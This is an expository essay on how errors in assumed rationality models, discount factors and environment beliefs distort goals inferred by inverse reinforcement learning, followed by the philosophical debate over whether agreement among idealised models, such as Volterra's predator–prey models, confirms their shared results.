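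Now suppose the agent prefers the far shop but goes to the near one out of habit on 70% of days. The observer infers that the near shop is worth $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85 points, more. This gets the agent's preference backwards, and watching for longer would only make the observer more confident in it. An observer using the Boltzmann model can still identify the preferred shop if the agent errs more or less often than expected, but not if a bias makes the worse action the more common one. People who give in to temptation most of the time have this kind of bias.

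Identifying the agent's favourite shop is enough to rank two shops, but not three. Suppose three shops are worth 3, 2 and 0 points to an agent that enters the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The observer infers that the two lesser shops are equally good, both 2.9 points below the best. Now suppose an assistant can either take the agent to the second-best shop or toss a coin to choose between the best and the worst. The coin toss is better under the inferred goal, but it would actually give the agent 1.5 points on average, compared with 2 from the second-best shop.

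An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can also infer the wrong preference from a maximum-causal-entropy agent. In their combined 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate compare a direct train with a slightly faster route that involves changes. Suppose the faster route is worth 1 point more if nothing goes wrong, but at the change only one of five actions catches the connection and the others are disastrous. On the direct train, all five actions are equally good. If the agent gives randomness a weight of 1, its bonus for randomness on the direct train is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 points. This is more than the 1 point it gives up, so it takes the direct train about 1.8 times as often as the faster route, and the observer concludes that the direct train is better.

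### Wrong discount factors and wrong environments

To compute the long-run value of an action, the observer also needs to know how steeply the agent discounts the future and how likely each action is to lead to each state. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are not robust to any error in either, even by the weaker standard of equivalence. The proof covers any model under which potential shaping or redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions never affect what happens next.

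A loan illustrates the problem with assuming the wrong discount factor. An agent can lend money, which loses it 90 points now and gains it 100 points one step later, or keep the money for 0 points. It discounts by a factor of 0.91 per step, so lending is worth $-90 + 0.91 \times 100 = 1$ point. If it is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, it lends 73% of the time. The observer knows $\beta$ but believes the discount factor is 0.89, so it looks for goals that make lending worth 1 point at 0.89.

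| Goal | Reward for lending | Reward for repayment | Value of lending at 0.91 | Value of lending at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's real goal | −90 | +100 | +1 | −1 |
| Inferred: enjoys lending | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Inferred: loves lending, hates repayment | +90 | −100 | −1 | +1 |

Both inferred goals fit the behaviour perfectly. An assistant that plans with the observer's factor of 0.89 would lend under either of them, although keeping the money is better under the real goal at that factor. If the assistant plans with the agent's own factor of 0.91, it still gives the wrong advice under the last goal in the table. The problem remains even when the mistake about the discount factor is smaller. With factors of 0.901 and 0.899, replacing the rewards of 90 and 100 with 900 and 1,000 gives the same values.

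This sensitivity is a problem because nobody knows people's discount factors precisely. Published estimates vary widely, and reinforcement learning researchers often choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid as an example of how an observer can be wrong about the environment. An agent that tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. Suppose one agent gets 1 point for any move that ends further right and loses 1 for any that ends further left. A second agent loses 1 point for moving straight right and gets 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns both agents 1 point on average, so they behave identically. If the grid weren't slippery, every step would go where the agent aimed, so the first agent would go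 right and the second would go left. An observer who watches them on the slippery grid but believes it isn't slippery will infer that both want to go right.

The same thing happens if the observer is right about the floor and the agent is wrong. The observer needs the probabilities that the agent used to choose its actions, so an agent's false beliefs about the world cause the same trouble as an observer's.

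Prior knowledge about the goal can help. If the observer knows that only one transition carries reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best, so a mistake about it does not harm that part of the inference.

### How large the error can get

These theorems treat two goals as either equivalent or not, so a slightly wrong goal and the opposite of the right goal count equally as failures. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), in which they measured the error, shows that this is not guaranteed.

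Measuring the difference between two goals takes some care. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves a reward function a long way without changing what the agent wants, while two functions with tiny rewards can be close together and yet be exact opposites. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called the STARC distance. To compute it, one takes each reward function and finds the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can turn it into, and then rescales the result to length 1. Writing $s(R)$ for this standardised version, the distance is

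$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert$$

A distance of 0 means that the two goals rank all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Two goals picked at random are usually about 0.5 apart. If an agent pursues the wrong goal, the worst-case loss, as a share of the difference between the agent's best and worst outcomes, is at least one constant times the distance and at most another constant times it.

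By this measure, an error of any size in $\beta$ does no harm, so two models that differ only in $\beta$ must agree on the ranking. An error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, removes any guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5. The observer then cannot be sure that the inferred goal is closer to the real one than a randomly chosen goal would be. In the loan example, the agent that loves lending and hates repayment is at distance 1 from the real one when both have a discount factor of 0.91.

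Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy itself, such as those that come from estimating it with limited data. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1, even for arbitrarily small errors, because nearly indifferent agents with opposite preferences behave almost alike. For example, an agent with $\beta = 1$ enters the near shop 50.25% of the time if it prefers that shop by 0.01 points and 49.75% of the time if it prefers the far shop by the same amount, so an error of half a percentage point in the estimated policy is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

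This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a nearly indifferent agent has little to lose. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the basic proof is a problem only for reward functions close to zero, which may be unlikely. Requiring large rewards does not solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel out. For example, the visitor to the town square who gains 9 points on arrival and loses 10 on leaving has no preference about visiting. To block this proof, one would have to require that the preferences left after such cancelling are strong.

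The loan example also depends on large rewards that nearly cancel, but they are harder to dismiss there because it is ordinary to pay a cost now for a slightly larger benefit later. The agent that loves lending and hates repayment is the part that seems far-fetched. All these theorems concern the worst case, in which a single pair of goals is enough to defeat a guarantee, and Skalse and Abate note that the inference might still work for most goals. If an investigator can name a set that contains the true goal with 95% probability, and the model is robust within that set, then the inferred goal is close to the true one with at least that probability, provided the algorithm is also restricted to goals in the set.

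### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues assume that the observer knows the form of the goal and lacks only some parameters $\theta$, such as the position of a landing pad. The observer chooses the parameters under which the observed actions are most probable, and the error in the goal is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

The measure of error in the rationality model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by its assumed probability. It is 0 if the model is exact. If the agent enters the near shop 95% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is about 0.17.

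Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously. For any data set and any assumed model, there is then an agent that deviates from the model as little as one likes, but whose true parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value.

In the illustration, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. An agent with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low numbers, and one with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high numbers. The observer sees the agent pick 1 once and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, but agents with $\theta$ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes the agent's overall behaviour.

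Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, for good reason. The quirk has to be at exactly the number that the observer happened to see. The deviation is also small only if the agent rarely picks a number in the interval, so the misleading observation is rare. When there are only a few distinct actions, such as choosing between two shops, the quirk can't be confined to a tiny interval.

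Their second theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that a single value of $\theta$ fits the data best under the true model. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. The expected squared error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

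Here $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true parameters and policy, $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the inferred parameters and assumed policy, and the average on the right is over the states the agent visits.

With plenty of data, a bound of this form follows from a short argument. No model can predict the agent better than the agent's own probabilities do, so adjusting $\theta$ from its true value can improve the average log-probability of the data by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance $d$ from the best-fitting ones predict the data worse by at least $cd^2/2$. So if the true parameters are at distance $d$, $cd^2/2$ can be at most the KL divergence. Since this bounds the squared distance, the KL divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the distance.

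Roughly, log-concavity requires that an action that becomes less appealing as a reward rises does not become more appealing again as the reward rises further. This is often true. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up has two separate ranges of $\theta$ to choose from, and a small error in the model could lead the observer to pick the wrong one.

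Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when the agent has the wrong discount factor or false beliefs about the environment. In both cases the bound is proportional to the size of the mistake, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. For discount factors $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$, it is

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*\rvert$$

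where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 670, compared with 0.16 for the quite noticeable misfit in the shop example. The formula shows that the error disappears as the mistake does, but for realistic discount factors it is far too loose to reassure anyone about a particular inference.

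### Tests with simulated and human players

Because the bounds are loose, the argument relies heavily on experiments. Hong and colleagues first simulated agents on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A goal square was worth 3 points, lava was worth nothing, and a waypoint was worth 1 point but trapped the agent. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The observer had to infer the goal square's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming that the agent knew these odds and had a discount factor of 0.98.

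Some of the simulated agents underestimated their chance of slipping and took dangerous routes to the goal, while others discounted too steeply and settled for the waypoint. On all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences never led to large errors.

Hong and colleagues next used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations in each of ten data sets. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as on the grids.

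Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players' pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. As they shifted the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position shrank.

The results are encouraging for problems of this kind, but the human test is easier than a real application because the assumed model was improved by blending in the policy that generated the data. Every change therefore moved the model closer to that policy. Researchers who add a bias from the psychological literature can't be sure they are improving their model, since they may correct one mistake and leave another that had been offsetting it.

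### Why the two groups disagree

The results differ mainly in which goals they allow. Skalse and Abate let the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state, so shaping and redistribution can produce infinitely many goals that fit the same behaviour. Strong log-concavity excludes this, because if shaping could change $\theta$ without changing behaviour, the probability of the agent's actions would be flat in that direction and $c$ would be zero. In the experiments, the observer inferred only one number, which left little room for such ambiguity.

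In the loan example, suppose the observer knows that repayment is worth 100 points and only has to infer the cost of lending. With the wrong discount factor of 0.89, the observer infers a cost of 88 instead of 90. This error is small and shrinks in proportion to the mistake about the discount factor, as Hong and colleagues would expect. If the observer didn't know the value of repayment, it could not rule out that the agent loves lending and hates repayment.

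The groups also measure error differently. If the true $\beta$ is 2.9 and the observer assumes 1, the observer will infer a difference of 2.9 points between the shops when the real difference is 1 point. Hong and colleagues would count this as a squared error of about 3.6, but Skalse and Abate would count it as no error, since the ranking is right. If the observer mistakes the nearly indifferent shoppers' preference of 0.01 points for its opposite, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is the largest possible.

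Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on the inferred goal, that a unique best-fitting goal is rare in practice, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues list similar points as limitations of their own work. The objections are fair, particularly if an assistant is going to act on the goal. An assistant that discounts by 0.89 and acts on an inferred cost of 88 points would still lend when it shouldn't. However, the STARC distance counts a reversed preference as a complete failure even when the agent's preference is weak.

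The theorems are compatible, and which of them applies depends on how much the investigator already knows about the goal. A better rationality model reliably leads to a more accurate inferred goal only if that knowledge, which is itself a normative assumption, rules out the strange alternatives.

The theorems also help in choosing which models to include in an admissible set. Trying several values of $\beta$ is easy but can't reveal a wrong ranking, because they must all give the same one. Varying the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about its environment is a harder test, since the inferred goal may well change.

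## The dispute between Levins and Orzack and Sober over agreement among models

Scientists checked results against several models long before anyone did so with inferred goals. The ecologist Richard Levins recommended the practice in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) as a way to get reliable results from models known to be partly false. In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among such models seldom gives a reason to believe what they agree on. Levins replied in the same journal issue, and philosophers still disagree about who was right.

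### Truth and independent lies

Ecologists can't put everything that happens in a lake or a forest into their equations. Levins argued that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Modellers therefore have to simplify, and each simplification makes the model false in some respect. A model's result may be due to the biology it includes or to one of these simplifications.

Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, the result is what he called a robust theorem, because it is relatively free of the details of any one model. Schupbach (2015), in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, quotes his summary that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The lies are the simplifications, and the intersection is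 whatever follows from all the models despite them. Levins derived one such theorem, that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, in three different ways.

*A strategy to what end?*, a historical study of the 1966 paper, points out that robustness in this sense belongs to a group of models, not to any single one. Modelers keep the models separate instead of combining them into one large system of equations, because the method depends on comparing their results.

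Levins gave no argument in 1966 for the claim that agreement among models makes a result more reliable. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), he explains that the claim had seemed "obvious to the point of triviality".

### The Volterra principle

Philosophers usually discuss the method with an example about fish. During the First World War, when there was less fishing in the Adriatic Sea, predatory fish became more abundant there. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had also found:

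$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - 0.1\,xy \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.05\,xy - 0.5\,y$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators, both in thousands. The coefficients are chosen for easy arithmetic. Prey multiply at a rate of 1 when nothing eats them. Predators attack them at a rate of 0.1 and turn each prey they eat into 0.5 new predators, which gives the 0.05 in the second equation. Predators die at a rate of 0.5.

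The predator population holds steady when births equal deaths, so $0.05x = 0.5$ and $x = 10$. The prey population holds steady when predators eat prey as fast as the prey reproduce, so $0.1y = 1$ and $y = 10$.

A biocide is anything that kills both species. One that removes each at a rate of 0.2 reduces prey growth to 0.8 and raises predator mortality to 0.7. The new equilibrium has $0.7/0.05 = 14$ thousand prey and $0.8/0.1 = 8$ thousand predators. There are more prey than before, even though the biocide kills both species at the same rate, because predators set the equilibrium level of their prey, and predators that die faster need more food to replace their losses.

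This result is called the Volterra principle. Fishing also acts as a biocide, so a war that stops it should raise the share of predators. In the example, that share would rise from 36% (8 of every 22 fish) to 50% (10 of every 20).

The equations contain obvious falsehoods. For one thing, prey without predators would multiply for ever. Giving them a carrying capacity of 100, the largest population that their environment can support, changes the first equation to

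$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\left(1 - \frac{x}{100}\right) - 0.1\,xy$$

The original model also gives prey nowhere to hide. In another version, 4,000 prey can shelter where predators can't reach them. The table shows each model's equilibrium, in thousands.

| Model | Prey, without and with biocide | Predators, without and with biocide |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 |
| Carrying capacity of 100 | 10 → 14 | 9 → 6.6 |
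| Shelter for 4 thousand prey | 14 → 18 | 14 → 10.3 |

The numbers differ, but in every row prey increase and predators decrease. In the original model, a disturbance makes the two populations cycle around their equilibrium forever, and the figures of 10 and 10 are then averages over the cycle. With a carrying capacity, the cycles die away. A modeller who followed Levins would keep the Volterra principle and treat the endless cycles as a product of the simplifications.

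### Orzack and Sober's three cases

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, ask what follows logically when several models all imply a result $R$. They distinguish three cases:

- Someone knows that at least one of the models is true. Then $R$ is true as well, even if nobody knows which model is the true one.
- Someone knows that all the models are false. Their agreement then doesn't make $R$ true, since false assumptions can lead to false conclusions as easily as to true ones.
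- Nobody knows whether any of the models is true. Then the agreement doesn't prove $R$ either.

Agreement among models guarantees a result only if at least one of them is true, and ecologists almost never have a true model. Levins himself called his models lies. Every model in the table is false of the Adriatic, because it contains far more than two species.

The models in the table also show how agreement can mislead. Suppose that real predators fight over territory, so that every thousand predators add 0.2 to the predator death rate. Without a biocide, the equilibrium is now 50 thousand prey and 10 thousand predators. With it, the equilibrium is 46 thousand prey and 8 thousand predators. The prey decrease, although all three models in the table imply an increase. The models share the false assumption that predators don't interfere with each other, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal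 the error.

Orzack and Sober also suspected Levins of offering a way to find the truth without observation. Weisberg (2006) writes in *Robustness Analysis* that they regard the method as a "nonempirical form of confirmation" that works only in unusual circumstances. The entries in the table are arithmetic and do not depend on whether there are fish in the Adriatic.

The complaint is more precise in terms of probability. Let $E$ be the wartime catch records. How strongly they support $R$ depends on how probable they are if $R$ is true and how probable they are if $R$ is false, and neither probability changes when someone derives $R$ from a second model. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends the value of robustness but accepts that robustness doesn't strengthen the direct evidence for a result.

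### Levins's core and auxiliaries

In their cases, Orzack and Sober treat a model as one long statement, which is false if any part of it is false. Levins objects that most scientific models are partly true, and that the problem is to find out which results follow from the true part. He therefore divides each model into a core and an auxiliary part. The core $C$, which all the models share, consists of relationships that the modeller either believes or wants to test. The auxiliaries $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on vary between models, and modellers include them for convenience or because each might hold in some cases.

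If the core implies $R$ together with each auxiliary, then

$$CV_1 + CV_2 + CV_3 + \dots = C\,(V_1 + V_2 + V_3 + \dots) \Rightarrow R$$

Two letters side by side mean "and", and the plus sign means "or". If the auxiliaries exhaust the admissible alternatives, at least one of them must be true, so the bracket is true. $C$ implies $R$ together with whichever one is true, so $C$ implies $R$ by itself.

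For example, algebra can cover every possible carrying capacity at once, while testing values one by one would never finish. For any capacity $K$, the biocide raises prey from 10 to 14 and lowers predators from $10 - 100/K$ to $8 - 140/K$. Both species survive the biocide as long as $K$ is above 17.5. An ecologist who knows that $K$ is above 17.5 can rely on the principle without measuring $K$ exactly, if the rest of the model is right. Levins describes the search for robust theorems as "determining how much we can get away with not knowing".

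Levins says that the logic of this argument is quite different from the logic that Orzack and Sober attribute to him, but the difference is smaller than he suggests. If the core is true and the auxiliaries are exhaustive, then one of the models $CV_1$, $CV_2$ and so on is true, and Orzack and Sober agree that $R$ follows in that case. His version is still useful to modellers because it requires only a core that they believe and a range of auxiliaries wide enough to include the truth, rather than a model that they believe in every detail.

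The formula is also useful when nobody knows whether the core is true. If $C$ implies $R$ whichever auxiliary is assumed, observing that $R$ is false counts against $C$, because a simplification cannot explain the failure. If $R$ followed only under one auxiliary, a defender of $C$ could give up that auxiliary instead.

In practice, the auxiliary assumptions seldom cover every possibility. Levins replies that a modeller can be more confident that $C$ implies $R$ as more of them are included. If they cover a wide enough range, one may conclude that $C$ usually implies $R$, which is "not very exciting as a mathematical theorem but may be good biology".

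This step is much weaker than the formula. It generalises from the auxiliaries that someone has tried to those that nobody has, and Levins gives no rule for how wide a range is enough. Testing many models doesn't solve this problem. Models with a thousand different carrying capacities would all confirm the principle for predators that ignore each other, without showing what happens when predators fight. Levins rightly says that the auxiliaries should differ as widely as possible, but following this advice requires some idea of which differences matter.

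Counting models is also somewhat arbitrary. In a related argument about generality, Orzack and Sober compare two equations for a growing population:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad\qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2$$

They call the second model more general because it includes the first as the case $\alpha = 0$. By the same reasoning, the original fish model is the case of infinite carrying capacity, and the first two rows of the table are a single model. Levins answers that the absence of a factor is different from a small amount of it, because even the slightest negative $\alpha$ changes how the population behaves. The fish model supports him, since any finite carrying capacity makes its cycles die away. But whether the two rows count as one model or two doesn't matter for the Volterra principle, because the algebra covers the same situations either way.

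### Where observation enters

Levins denies that his method bypasses observation. In his account, modellers use observation to choose the core and decide which auxiliaries are plausible, and again to test predictions that follow from the core. Between these steps, robustness helps them find out what the core implies when they can't prove it in general.

The probability of $R$ is at least the probability of $C$, plus the probability that $R$ holds if $C$ does, minus 1. (The conditional "$R$ holds if $C$ does" is false only when $C$ is true and $R$ is not.) Suppose that surveys of what fish eat make an ecologist 90% confident in the core, and that the ecologist is 80% confident that the core, if true, leads to the Volterra principle in this sea. The principle then has a probability of at least 70%. If the ecologist works through more models and becomes 95% confident in the link, the minimum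 rises to 85% without any new observations of fish.

The gain depends on the surveys. If the ecologist were only 10% confident in the core, the same 95% would guarantee the principle only a 5% probability. So Levins can explain how agreement among models may properly raise confidence in a claim about the world, and Orzack and Sober are right that the agreement can't do this alone. The ecologist is entitled to go from 80% to 95% only if the new models varied something that might have mattered, and the calculation doesn't show that they did.

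### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg responded to Orzack and Sober by distinguishing finding a robust theorem from confirming it, two tasks that Levins had conflated. On Weisberg's account, robustness analysis is a four-step procedure for finding robust theorems and does not confirm them.

1. Examine a group of models for a result that they all imply. In the fish models, this is the increase in prey and decrease in predators under a biocide. The endless cycles fail this test.
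2. Look for the structure in the models that produces the result. Here it is negative coupling: more predators make the prey population grow more slowly, and more prey make the predator population grow faster.
3. Combine the two into a conditional statement about real things. Other things being equal, if a predator and its prey are negatively coupled, a general biocide will increase the prey and reduce the predators.
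4. Find out when the connection fails. Weisberg calls this stability analysis.

In the example, stability analysis finds at least two kinds of case in which the biocide reduces the prey instead of increasing them. In the first, predators fight each other enough that every thousand of them add more than 0.1 to the death rate. Below 0.1, the biocide still increases the prey. In the second, the biocide is too strong for a poor environment. With a carrying capacity of 12, the same dose wipes out the predators, and prey fall from 10 to 9.6. In both cases the species are negatively coupled before the biocide is applied, so coupling alone doesn't guarantee that the prey will increase, and "other things being equal" has to cover many conditions.

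Weisberg holds that the procedure doesn't itself confirm the theorem, but that robust theorems are likely to be true. Their support comes from what Weisberg calls low-level confirmation. Ecologists have evidence that equations of this general kind can describe how populations grow and how predators affect them. If so, the mathematical consequences of those relationships should also occur in a real population that has them. Ecologists then have to establish by observation that a particular sea contains a negatively coupled pair of species and that nothing there breaks the connection.

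This concedes much of what Orzack and Sober wanted. It also clarifies what robustness analysis is good for, because a precise conditional statement with a list of known exceptions is far easier to test than a complicated model. But the list contains only the exceptions someone thought to look for, so a modeller who never considered fighting predators would state the same theorem with too much confidence.

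### The objection about tautologies

Several other philosophers tried to show with probability theory that robustness does provide confirmation. Casini and Landes (2024), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, took a case from macroeconomics and proved that agreement among highly idealised models can raise the probability of an empirical hypothesis, even if the models' auxiliary assumptions are not fully independent. Schupbach developed an account in which agreement supports a hypothesis by eliminating rival explanations. For example, the Volterra principle might appear only because the prey in the model can't hide. Deriving it from a model with shelter eliminates that explanation. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions how far this kind of reasoning works for models.

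Orzack and Sober returned to the question with the philosopher Brian McLoone in *What is the Epistemic Status of Derivational Robustness?* (2025). Derivational robustness, which Levins described, occurs when a result follows from several models with a common core. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts of how such robustness provides confirmation depend on conditioning on tautologies, and so don't show that anyone learns anything from it.

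To condition on a statement is to update one's probabilities on learning that it is true. A tautology is a statement that logic alone makes true. "The model with a carrying capacity implies the Volterra principle" is a statement of this kind, because it has the form "these equations imply that result". Standard probability theory gives every such truth a probability of 1. If $T$ is the tautology and $H$ any hypothesis, then

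$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } T)}{P(T)} = \frac{P(H)}{1} = P(H)$$

Learning $T$ changes nothing, whatever $H$ is. The theory describes a logically omniscient reasoner, meaning one who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Such a reasoner would have known the whole table of fish numbers on first seeing the equations. McLoone, Orzack and Sober point out that Schupbach's account implicitly drops this assumption, since an omniscient reasoner would already know whether the next model implies the result.

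Their argument is valid, but it applies to every piece of mathematics. A logically omniscient reasoner, who already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, would learn nothing from any proof, but people do. Physicists had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity, the theory became much more credible, although only the derivation was new. The argument therefore shows that standard probability theory can't describe what real scientists learn from agreement among models, not that they learn nothing. Anyone who says robustness provides confirmation needs an account of reasoning without logical omniscience, and McLoone, Orzack and Sober explicitly invite one.

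### Reasoning without logical omniscience

In Lehtinen's account, modellers begin uncertain about which assumptions a result needs, and they revise their beliefs as they derive it from different models. He proposes two rules. If a modeller derives $R$ from a new combination of assumptions that includes $X$, the probability of $R$ given $X$ should rise. If the modeller derives $R$ without $X$, that probability should fall, and if earlier derivations assumed $X$, the probability that $R$ needs $X$ drops to zero.

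Lehtinen applies them to the Volterra principle. The core assumption is negative coupling, and the original model adds three auxiliary assumptions: prey can't take cover, predator population growth doesn't depend on predator density, and the biocide affects both species proportionally. When modellers let the prey take cover and still derive the principle, they learn that it doesn't depend on the assumption about cover. This strengthens the link between the principle and the remaining assumptions, including the core.

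Deriving the principle without an assumption strengthens the link more if the modellers had seriously suspected that assumption. The following calculation is in the spirit of Lehtinen's argument but is not Lehtinen's own. Suppose an ecologist gives a probability of 50% to the hypothesis that coupling produces the principle under all realistic conditions. If the hypothesis is true, the model with shelter must produce the principle. If it is false, the ecologist thinks the model has an even chance of producing it anyway. When the model does produce the principle, the probability of the hypothesis rises to $0.5/(0.5 + 0.25)$, or 67%. If the ecologist had been 95% sure that shelter makes no difference, it would rise only to 51%. If the next model has fiercely fighting predators, which the ecologist considers realistic, and does not produce the principle, the probability falls to zero.

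The rules have to deal with an old puzzle about irrelevant additions. Someone could add "the moon is made of green cheese" to the fish equations and derive the Volterra principle from the enlarged set. This seems to raise the probability of the principle given the claim about the moon. Lehtinen answers that the derivation also works without that claim, so the second rule removes any credit the claim might have gained.

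A harder problem is that the first rule credits every assumption the models share. The derivation with shelter strengthens the principle's link to coupling, but also its links to the assumptions about predator density and the biocide. The density assumption matters, as the fighting predators show, but the biocide need not be proportional in the original model. If it removes prey at a rate of 0.3 and predators at 0.1, prey still rise to 12 and predators still fall to 7. The modeller can find out which shared assumptions matter only by varying the models further, not from the agreement between the first two derivations.

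The rules also measure something different from what a robust theorem states. Lehtinen interprets the probability of $R$ given $C$ as the probability that $C$ is necessary for deriving $R$, but the theorem "if $C$, then $R$" requires that $C$ be sufficient for $R$ when other things are equal. Lehtinen mentions models of racial segregation, in which mild preferences for neighbours of one's own race are enough to segregate a city, though racist city planning could also do so. Neither cause is necessary, but "if people have these preferences, the city segregates" may still be true. Dropping auxiliaries does bring a modeller closer to showing that the core is sufficient, so the rules often point in the right direction, but the argument for them would be stronger if it distinguished necessity from sufficiency.

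### From derivations to evidence

Lehtinen agrees with Orzack and Sober that strengthening the link between core and result in this way is non-empirical confirmation. He argues that it leads to empirical confirmation only indirectly, when observations also support some part of the models.

His main example is climate modelling, where the core is the warming effect of added carbon dioxide. Climate models that treat clouds and ice differently all reproduce the measured rise in temperature and predict a further rise. If both results are robust, there is reason to think that both depend on the same core. The measurements then support the core, which in turn supports the forecast. If only the past rise were robust, the forecast might still depend on a false assumption about clouds.

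Failures to derive a result also matter. Climate scientists run their models without the added carbon dioxide, and these runs typically don't reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. If they did, the measured warming would no longer be a reason to trust the core or the forecast. Deriving the same result again can therefore reduce the support for a hypothesis. This makes sense if support depends on which assumptions the result needs rather than on how often it is derived.

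McLoone separately objects that if the models share an assumption known to be false, the combination of core and assumption has zero probability, and no evidence can raise it. Lehtinen replies that by this standard nobody could confirm an idealised model. Modellers may have good reasons to think that a false assumption makes no difference before they have removed it. The reply is fair, but those reasons come from knowledge of the subject, not from the agreement among the models.

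Lehtinen argues only that robustness raises confidence, not that it makes confidence high, and adds that the support "may never be very strong". In an earlier paper, *Derivational Robustness and Independence* (2024), he wrote that high confidence would require showing that the result is independent of every false assumption. Levins's formula has the same requirement, stated as exhaustive auxiliaries, and Orzack and Sober state it as a set that contains a true model.

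The two sides are close on the logic. Orzack and Sober have established that agreement among models adds no observations, and that false models can agree on a false result. Levins has established that modellers can learn what a core implies without believing any of their models in full, and that evidence for the core then becomes evidence for the result. Neither side has a general way to tell whether the assumptions nobody has varied are harmless.

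Lehtinen's comparison with experiments suggests how to judge a particular case. Repeating a measurement can be informative because the instrument might have erred the first time, but repeating a derivation from the same assumptions adds nothing. Three fish models that all leave out fighting among predators are therefore no better than one as evidence that fighting doesn't matter, however much they differ in other ways.

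## What agreement among rationality models adds to a goal attribution

Like the fish models, rationality models can share a gap. The 5% error model and the Boltzmann model, for example, both assume that the agent saw the far shop. How much their agreement should count depends partly on arithmetic and partly on which other models belong in the comparison.

### Levins's scheme applied to goals

In Levins's terms, the core is the observed behaviour plus the claim that some goal produced it. The auxiliaries are the rationality models, and the result is the goal attribution.

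Inferring a goal requires observing the agent, whereas ecologists can derive the Volterra principle without observing any fish. Orzack and Sober's objection to confirmation without observation is therefore less of a concern here, since each inference is already empirical. But every inference uses the same behaviour, so trying another model adds no new observations.

A bigger difference concerns the auxiliary assumptions. Levins wanted them to cover as many possibilities as they could, because if they cover every possibility, the core implies the result by itself. But no goal attribution holds across the full set of planners, so an investigator knows in advance that the behaviour alone doesn't imply the goal, and agreement among a few models can't be evidence that it does.

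The agreement supports a more modest theorem whose core contains more assumptions. The 5% error model and every Boltzmann model with $\beta$ above zero assume that the agent sees both shops and mostly does what serves its goal. If an agent meets these assumptions and enters the near shop, it probably prefers that shop. The investigator then needs evidence for the assumptions added to the core.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, sort assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism of interest and ought to be roughly true. Galilean assumptions leave out other influences to isolate that mechanism. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. A result that depends on a tractability assumption is suspect, whereas one that depends on a Galilean assumption points to a new factor worth investigating.

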